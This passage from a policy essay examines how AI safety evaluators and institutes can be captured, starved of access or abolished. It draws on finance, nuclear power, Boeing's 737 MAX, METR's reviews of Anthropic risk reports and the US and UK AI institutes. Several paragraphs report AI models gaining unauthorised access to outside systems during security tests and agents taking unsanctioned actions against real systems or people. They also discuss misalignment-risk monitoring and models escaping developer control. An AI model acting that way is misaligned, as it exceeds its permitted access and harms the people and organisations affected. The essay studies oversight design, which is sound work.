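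A purely voluntary authority would mostly avoid this problem because it would exercise no public power, but companies could leave it. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest US investment banks under a voluntary programme. By September 2008 one had failed, one had been sold hurriedly to avoid bankruptcy and a third had agreed to a sale. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He pointed out that the banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which had weakened the programme's authority.

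Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, also draws on the history of finance. He thinks a self-regulatory organisation could help govern AI but can never replace public oversight, and he worries about a system that favours a few incumbents and their investors. The banks' failures show how little a regulator can demand from firms that are free to leave, but they don't prove that a compulsory programme would have saved the banks, because weak supervision was only one of many causes.

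### Paying for rules and tests separately

Much of the danger in industry funding comes from putting every job in one organisation. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work in three. People without industry funding would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

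Having foundations and governments fund the writing of specifications, and companies fund the testing, is one of the better uses of mixed funding, because each source pays for the work where it can do least harm. Writing specifications requires people rather than data centres, so foundations and governments could probably afford it. Testing is expensive, but the companies have the money and computers to do it. Thomas estimates that one good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million a year, nearly nine times as much as Wallsten's whole institute.

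Nguyen and colleagues would also tie funding to access in a single multi-year contract, so that a company could not keep paying while it quietly stopped sharing its unreleased models. They warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies and that some of its findings would be dangerous to publish, a problem FINRA never faced with brokers. They want rules on what is classified to be set before the first such finding, because otherwise officials will tend to classify more and more, which a company with an embarrassing result would probably welcome.

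The Cato commentary proposes dividing the work by subject instead. One private body would handle cybersecurity under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another would handle biological risks under the health department. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Each agency would have enough expertise to catch a lenient body, and comparing the bodies would help expose a weak one. But companies might steer their models towards the easiest regulator, a risk acknowledged in the commentary. It is also less obvious which agency would be responsible for models that escape their developers' control.

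### Rules that keep smaller companies out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Gomez has a commercial interest in making this objection, but the three companies founding the standards body have at least as large an interest in the rules.

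The simplest way common standards can hurt a small company is by raising its costs. If testing and documenting a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Thomas argues that the cost of taking part is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They are probably right about fees, since few companies that can train such a model would fail because of the cost of testing it.

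The content of the rules worries open-source developers more. A standard that required every company to be able to withdraw a model after release would effectively ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even if it didn't mention them. No company can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule once models become dangerous enough, but it would also remove the cheapest competition that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face, and nobody could tell from the text which motive was behind it.

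The frontier threshold has the same ambiguity. Thomas would initially set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training and let the supervisor, not the members, change it. That seems wise, because the threshold determines who pays and votes. In Hassabis's plan, the standards body itself would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model.

Competition law gives excluded companies some protection. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. An AI authority without a statute behind it could face similar lawsuits, particularly if its members agreed to delay their products. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. The exception should be narrow and cover shared tests and incident reports, because a broad one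 would remove the main remedy that a company like Cohere has.

Smaller companies could also benefit from common standards. A hospital that has never heard of a developer might buy its model if the model had passed the same tests as Google's. Whether smaller companies benefit depends mostly on who can vote on the tests, so the founders could give developers outside the three a fixed share of the industry seats from the start.

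### Why nuclear operators police one another

The strongest case for self-policing by industry comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its teams of inspectors, many on loan from other operators, spend weeks at a plant and grade it from 1 to 5. The institute presents the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so those with badly run plants have to face peers who have seen the grades.

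In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that each operator had a reason to care how the others ran their plants, because they believed one more serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. In 1980 the typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the early 2000s it usually had no such shutdowns. Better equipment and stricter public regulation must account for some of the decline.

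Financial incentives reinforced the fear. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns. The operators also own a mutual insurer that requires them to belong to the institute and considers the institute's grades when setting premiums.

Even so, shame and insurance did not always work. For years the institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company did little until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stepped in. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. The institute then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

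| What supports industry policing | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Every operator helps to pay for a large accident | None, though a disaster could bring new rules for everyone |
| Pressure from insurers | A mutual insurer requires membership and uses the grades | No insurer with a comparable hold |
| A public regulator | A federal commission can close a plant | Occasional intervention, no permanent licensing system |
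| Limited rivalry | Mostly regional monopolies when the institute began | Direct competition for customers, staff and investors |

The AI companies share some of the operators' fear. The Hugging Face breach was OpenAI's, but it added to the demand for rules that would bind its competitors too. The companies' fear is weaker, though, because each can hope to gain customers from a rival's disaster. A utility in Ohio could not hope for that in 1979 because it could not sell electricity to households in Pennsylvania.

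Like the nuclear operators, electricity companies got an effective arrangement only after a disaster. They had long written voluntary reliability standards for their grid. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made such standards compulsory under a federal agency. In *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Covino recommends this model for AI and says Congress must assign a technically competent agency to oversee it.

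Congress could create some of these conditions sooner. It could require every frontier company to carry insurance and to contribute, say, up to $1 billion if another company's model caused more damage than that company's insurance covered. Google would then have a direct financial reason to want OpenAI inspected properly. The nuclear institute keeps its grades from the public, partly because operators speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. An AI authority that copied this secrecy might learn more from the companies, but outsiders could not tell whether it was strict with them.

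## Influence through access, expertise and staff

Suppose the institute in the running example has its $250 million endowment and a board that no AI company chose. The company can no longer withhold a grant, but it still owns the records that would show whether its chief executive has ever overruled the safety team. It can also offer the institute's best scholar a job at twice her salary. The company's researchers are among the people whose respect the institute's scholars most want. These things give the company some influence over the yearly assessment that the institute's accounts would not show.

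### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed Boeing's engineers, though not its money. Congress set the agency's budget, and the law let the agency demand documents about a new aircraft and refuse to certify the design. But for decades the FAA has authorised manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

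About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By November 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans for a new aircraft, the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. The FAA lost track of it in stages:

1. Boeing described a system that would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.
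2. During testing in 2016, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.
3. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
4. Boeing asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

MCAS relied on a single sensor. When it received false readings on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, it repeatedly forced the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. (A jury acquitted one of them the following year.)

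This is a stronger case of capture than most by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Boeing admitted deception that affected a specific decision. But Congress had also pressed the FAA to delegate more, and 45 supervisors might have missed the change even if everyone at Boeing had been candid. The FAA's legal powers did not help, because engineers who did not know about the change could not ask for documents about it.

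### A critic that needs the company's permission

Staff at METR, a non-profit evaluator, know frontier models well, but they depend on companies' consent to see anything confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers and staff interviews, all of which Anthropic chose to provide. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

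On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

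Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

METR (2026) had already published a critical review in May, which found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate research. METR also published an updated review, which anticipated changes to the report, and an appendix explaining how the two versions differed.

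So an evaluator that depends on access can criticise the company that grants it. The company's veto still limits what outsiders can conclude, because they see only the reviews it allows. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in October, which presumably made its criticism easier for Anthropic to accept than a finding of high risk would have been.

The terms have since improved. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR now has "employee-like access" because the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants outsiders to examine the rest. Six METR employees can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require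 them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's first reports from this deeper access came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But the redactions mean that the public can check less of what METR learned from its deeper access.

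The access did reveal something outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

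*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes and METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. The paper is right about METR's power, since METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can make the public better informed, and Anthropic would now attract attention if it ended the six evaluators' access. The prospect of that attention helps protect the access, but this protection would weaken if several companies ended such access together.

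### Too much to read

A company can also influence a body by giving it too much information. In a 2010 article, the American law professor Wendy Wagner called this information capture. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they ignore a serious objection. Companies can therefore influence a rule without saying anything false, by filing thousands of pages that officials have to work through. Groups with less money drop out because they cannot keep up, so officials spend most of their time on the companies' arguments.

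Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

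The result makes it less likely that businesses are overwhelming officials with research. But Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing comments of equal length largely leaves that out. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters. Trade associations, which typically represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to their associations.

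An evaluator inside an AI company has to search a very large volume of records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its own model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

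Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 77 working years. METR's six employees would have to rely on automated searches, and whoever designs a search largely determines what it finds. Random sampling would help only with common problems. A sample of 30,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one in 10,000, but almost no chance of including any of four incidents among 481 million. An evaluator therefore needs the right to run its own searches on the raw records, preferably with a model from another company.

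### Hiring from the companies and losing people to them

Staff move between evaluators and the companies they assess. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to avoid annoying it, although neither of these moves is evidence of a favour.

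She might also try to impress it by being tough. Research on other professions supports both possibilities. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for law firms that defend clients against the agency had generally been more aggressive enforcers. The findings may differ because law firms want people who can fight a case, while patent applicants mainly want their patents granted.

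Both incentives could operate in AI. A company may want to hire the safety researcher who found the worst flaws in its models, but when hiring a policy adviser it may prefer someone whom regulators like and who has never embarrassed it.

Hiring away an institution's staff can weaken it even if nobody softens a report. If a company hired two of METR's six embedded evaluators, METR would lose a third of the team that knew the company best. Wallsten's fourteen scholars would be just as vulnerable to such losses, particularly if only one or two of them understood a company's monitoring system.

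Companies can also influence researchers without hiring them. Semafor reports that OpenAI gave 14 outside policy projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, which would be unlikely to buy the loyalty of an established think tank such as the American Enterprise Institute, one of the recipients. But OpenAI asked for research on AI's economic and social effects and on ways to address them, so it helped decide which questions these researchers would study.

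### Seeing things the company's way

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak describes how regulators can come to share an industry's worldview while sincerely trying to serve the public. He says this "cultural capture" can arise because regulators are more easily persuaded by people who seem like themselves, have higher status, or know them socially. Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from being convinced by a good argument.

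Embedding evaluators in a company probably increases this risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One said he had seen capture set in within three weeks. These supervisors had public salaries and legal powers, which METR's staff lack.

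METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR's staff could not meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. METR's published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But a shared outlook might affect what reviewers take for granted more than whether they criticise. For example, they could harshly criticise a company's monitoring system but never ask whether the company should be training more powerful models at all.

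### What two studies of AI policy can show

In the best-known interview study of these channels in AI policy, Wei and colleagues spoke to 17 experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 named advocacy, 10 academic capture (influence over researchers), nine information management, seven cultural capture through status, and seven media capture.

These numbers reflect what people close to AI policy have noticed, but they don't measure how often each channel is used or how well it works, because several experts may have been thinking of the same episode. Cultural capture may rank low partly because it is hard to see, especially for people who share the culture.

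Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reviewed research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They then hand-coded 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over how people discuss AI and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of privacy, copyright, labour and competition law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch.

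This is useful evidence about the forms that industry influence takes in public. But the sample includes only what journalists chose to report, so it misses private meetings that leave no trace, and two articles may describe the same lobbying. The definition is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's. A company can argue openly against a rule, rightly or wrongly, without having captured anyone.

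Neither study measured whether policy came out differently, and companies can get plenty of attention without getting their way. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Researchers could measure capture by comparing successive drafts of an AI law with what companies privately requested and checking whether the changes had other plausible causes. That would require access to officials' records, which neither study had.

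### Legal rights, skilled staff and published dissent

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. The Boeing case suggests that a right to request documents should come with a duty on companies to report important changes without being asked. Congress imposed such a duty on aircraft makers after the crashes. For AI, the law could also let someone other than the company decide which redactions are necessary, and protect evaluators from being removed for an unwelcome finding.

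Legal rights to information are of little use to a body that cannot interpret what it receives. By Thomas's estimate of what good AI engineers are paid, a team of twenty would cost more than Wallsten's whole annual budget. A standards authority with a levy could afford such a team, but a small institute would have to share engineers with other bodies or specialise in questions about companies' conduct, which require fewer engineers.

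Cooling-off periods make it harder to trade leniency for a job. For two years after leaving the FAA, for instance, inspectors may not deal with the agency on behalf of an airline or manufacturer they oversaw. Two years is a long time in AI, so a two-year ban on joining the companies would put off some of the best applicants. The institute could instead ban such moves for one year and pay people while they wait. If two scholars left each year on salaries of $300,000, this would cost $600,000, about 5% of Wallsten's budget. A cooling-off period would not address the influence of scholars who had absorbed a company's outlook before they arrived.

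Rotation and dissent are more promising responses to that problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but limits how many years they can stay at one site. An AI evaluator could rotate its staff between companies, although it would lose some of their knowledge each time.

An AI governance body could also let any member of its team publish a signed dissent. A House committee investigating the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on how to protect the aircraft's rudder cables from engine debris. If the specialists had been able to publish their objections, the managers would have had to defend the decision in public. Publishing dissent requires few resources, but it works only if someone on the team disagrees, so the body should recruit some people from fields such as aviation safety and financial auditing.

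### Doing without access

Wallsten's institute would avoid most of this because it needs no access, and it could criticize companies bluntly. The Future of Life Institute, also an outsider, already does so in its AI Safety Index, which Wallsten cites. In 2025 the index gave none of seven leading companies an overall grade above C+, or a grade above D for planning against existential risk.

Whether this would be enough depends on the question.

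| Question | What the institute could learn without access |
|---|---|
| Does the safety framework let the chief executive overrule the safety team? | The answer, if the published text is clear |
| Has the chief executive ever done so? | Little, unless someone leaks it or a court releases records |
| How many serious incidents has the company had? | Only those that the company or a victim discloses |
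| Does the public risk report match the private one? | Nothing, unless an evaluator has read both |
| Would a safety rule drive development abroad? | A good deal, from economic data and past regulation |

Wallsten is therefore right about much of his research programme, because models of competition between companies and studies of how past rules backfired do not require anyone's internal records. His plan to investigate governance failures and produce "shared facts" is much more doubtful. An institute without access would have reported three incidents at Anthropic in early August 2026, because Anthropic itself had not yet found the fourth.

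A company could also influence the yearly assessment by publishing a detailed description of its best safeguards and a vague one of its worst. The institute would still have to worry about influence through staff and shared outlook, since its twenty to thirty annual visitors could include people who hope to work for the companies or have just left them.

The institute could partly make up for its lack of access by using the work of evaluators who have it. It could compare their findings with companies' public claims and record how much each company redacts. METR's right to disclose redactions makes this possible at Anthropic. The institute would have to trust METR's account of what it saw, but it could criticise both METR and Anthropic without losing anything. If Anthropic ended METR's access, the institute could report that in its next assessment.

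## Abolition, loss of political support and drift from the mandate

An institute can fail even if it takes no money from companies and doesn't need their records. A new government can change its mandate, its host can stop it from hiring, or its staff can settle into easier work. The director in the running example might publish the paragraph about the chief executive and keep every donor, but find ten years later that nobody is writing the assessment any more.

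### The American and British institutes

The American and British AI safety institutes both opened in 2023 and changed their names in 2025. Wallsten writes that the two have "already degraded", which by late 2026 was mostly true of the American institute but mostly false of the British one.

When the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called its earlier mission "censorship". But the center kept testing models. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. This conclusion suited the administration, but outsiders could at least read how the center had reached it.

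ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has since stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency now also runs the center. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

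The claims about the White House rest on unnamed sources. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, both of which it could use. The center, now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The government still tests AI, though. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, with no outside validation. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not release it, according to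 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some work is still published. In October the data company Scale released a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so even this test came from a company with ties to an AI developer. The main loss is that the public no longer learns what the government finds, so outsiders cannot judge how strict a test is.

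When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope, as Wallsten says, but it has since gained money and standing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it. The institute has published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. It has also found that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

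The institute has also disclosed its own accidents. In July 2026 it reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof those methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's office published the letter the next day.

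That letter is good evidence of the institute's influence but weak evidence of its independence, because Burnham agreed with it. On the day he released it, he called for a G-20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. A harder test of independence would be a report that embarrassed a company the government needed. Such a conflict could easily arise, because the Treasury's October plan includes a biosecurity laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is twice what the government is contributing. The institute doesn't receive these credits, but the ministers who control it will want the companies to keep supplying them.

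The institute also has no power to block a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Britain, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

The British institute has about as little legal protection as the American one. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers could rename it again or shrink it without passing a law. Its closeness to government has helped it so far. Until September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But that closeness would also make it easier for a hostile prime minister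 to redirect the institute.

A public body can lose its funding in a single vote, even if its board is politically balanced. From the early 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It cost about $22 million a year. After Republicans won control of Congress, they ended its funding in 1995 to save money. They never repealed the law that created the office, but it had no other source of income, so it closed. Gavi, by contrast, could carry on with a smaller budget after its American funding stopped.

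### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 countries as founding members and plenty of political support, but it lasted only four years as a separate body. Canada and France wanted an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel, while the United States joined partly to shape the partnership and isolate China.

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) identifies three weaknesses in the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France set up centres in Montreal and Paris to oversee the working groups, so other members felt little ownership of the work. Funding was unreliable because the founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it almost impossible to give money to centres that belonged to other governments, and staff kept leaving as a result.

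The members had also never agreed on what the partnership was for. Its experts thought they would recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that the partnership should produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that hosted the partnership's secretariat, developed definitions and other tools that governments could apply.

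In July 2024 the OECD announced that it would merge the partnership into its own work on AI, although the partnership's membership had nearly doubled to 29 countries. The partnership kept its name, and its experts joined an OECD network. The Brookings commentary predicts that the combination will be stronger than its parts, but that forecast was made only two months after the announcement.

The partnership failed without anyone capturing or attacking it. The Brookings commentary recommends that any new international body secure at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Wallsten's first-year budget of $3–5 million is at or below that minimum, although a research institute in one country is simpler to run. Agreement on what an institution should do probably matters as much as its funding. If a government funded Wallsten's institute to produce practical tools and a foundation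 funded it to judge AI companies, the director could face the same dispute.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had money and a clear subject, but it depended on the university's philosophy faculty, to which it belonged. Its annual funding grew from roughly £1 million to several million pounds, and in 2018 it won a grant worth up to £13.3 million. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising, and in 2023 it declined to renew contracts. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

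The institute attributed its closure to administrative friction. Wallsten notes that some accounts also mention controversies about its director. The best known arose in 2023, three years after the freeze began, so it cannot explain the freeze, though it may have made the institute harder to defend. Much of the public account comes from the institute's side, and the faculty may have had reasons that never became public.

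The faculty had stopped the institute from accepting new money, so more donors would not have saved it. Some of its work survived through GovAI, its former governance group, which left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Founders who want a university's prestige could set up an independent non-profit from the start to employ the staff and hold the money, then sign an affiliation agreement with the university. The university could still end the affiliation, but the non-profit would keep its researchers and funds. Wallsten thinks CSET is vulnerable at Georgetown in the same way as the Oxford institute was.

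### RAND and the pull of easier questions

RAND has survived for almost eighty years, but the way it chooses its questions has changed. In its early years, the US Air Force paid for most of its work through a broad contract that left researchers considerable freedom. For example, when the Air Force asked in the early 1950s where to put its bomber bases, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter turned this into the more important question of whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack.

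RAND now says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It runs four federally funded research centres and uses donations and a modest endowment for projects that are too new or too urgent to attract clients. Wallsten, relying on a history by Jean-Loup Samaan, also lists weaker ties to universities as a cause of RAND's decline.

"Decline" is a little harsh. RAND's Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s and randomly assigned families to plans with different charges, remains one of the most important studies of health care costs. Clients can also ask good questions, but they are less likely to pay someone to tell them they have asked the wrong one, which is roughly what Wohlstetter did.

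RAND's history complicates the case for mixed funding, because it did its most original work when it had one dominant funder and now has many. The terms of the money may matter more than the number of funders. Researchers with a single broad grant are free to change the question they study, while a dozen contracts for specific studies can fill their time with questions their funders chose. Several funders would protect an AI institute's agenda only if most of them gave general support.

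Institutions are drawn towards easily measured work for a similar reason. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends heavily on the measurable tasks, the worker will neglect the others, so a flat wage can produce better work than a bonus.

If a donor decides whether to renew an AI institute's grant by counting its publications, the institute's scholars have a reason to avoid investigating companies, even if the donor has no wish to protect them. A scholar could spend six months trying to find out why a company departed from its safety framework and might learn nothing. In the same time, she could write three surveys of published frameworks.

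Wallsten thinks an unclear purpose makes drift worse, because researchers without a shared goal often cannot tell important questions from merely interesting ones. He also cites Diana Rhoten's 2004 study of six interdisciplinary research centres. Rhoten found that most were loose collections of individuals rather than teams working on a defined problem, even though they had enough money and motivated researchers.

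He offers no full solution, but drift is easier to detect than capture because it shows in how people spend their time. The institute could publish the share of staff time spent on the yearly assessment. If this fell from 40% to 15% over five years, outsiders could ask why before the assessment disappeared.

### How long institutions last

In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973, a loss of only about 0.3% a year. This seemed to support the common assumption that government agencies never die. But these organisations had already survived until 1923, and Kaufman's comparison missed any that opened and closed between the two dates.

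David Lewis avoided this problem by following more than 400 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. In a 2002 article, he found that 62% of them had ended. If the government created them at an even pace and they were all equally likely to end in any given year, that likelihood was roughly 5% a year. Agencies were more likely to end once their political opponents took power. In later work, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer.

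Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Many ended after wars and other outside shocks. Young organisations with few members and weak central structures were especially vulnerable to such shocks.

Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) tested which features helped 150 international organisations survive between 1815 and 2014. Only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect on whether an organisation died. Treaty clauses that let an organisation adapt to new circumstances made no detectable difference. Organisations with weaker institutions, or with members who wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced by a successor, which is close to what happened to the Global Partnership on AI.

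Wallsten's institute would have 26 permanent staff. Hiring more might not protect it, because governments may give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. A large staff may also defend an organisation that has stopped being useful. In a 2018 study of international economic organisations, Julia Gray found that about 52% were functioning and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals.

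None of these samples consists of private institutes with mixed funding, and none of the studies measures capture. The studies still show that founders should plan for closure, but they cannot be used to predict when a particular AI institute will close.

### Whether older bodies are more captured

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulators have a life cycle. During gestation, public anger about an industry leads to a new law. The young agency is energetic but inexperienced, and its opponents are well organised. As it matures, the public loses interest and the agency learns to avoid conflict. In old age it relies on routine and precedent, and sees its job as keeping the industry healthy. A scandal may start the cycle again.

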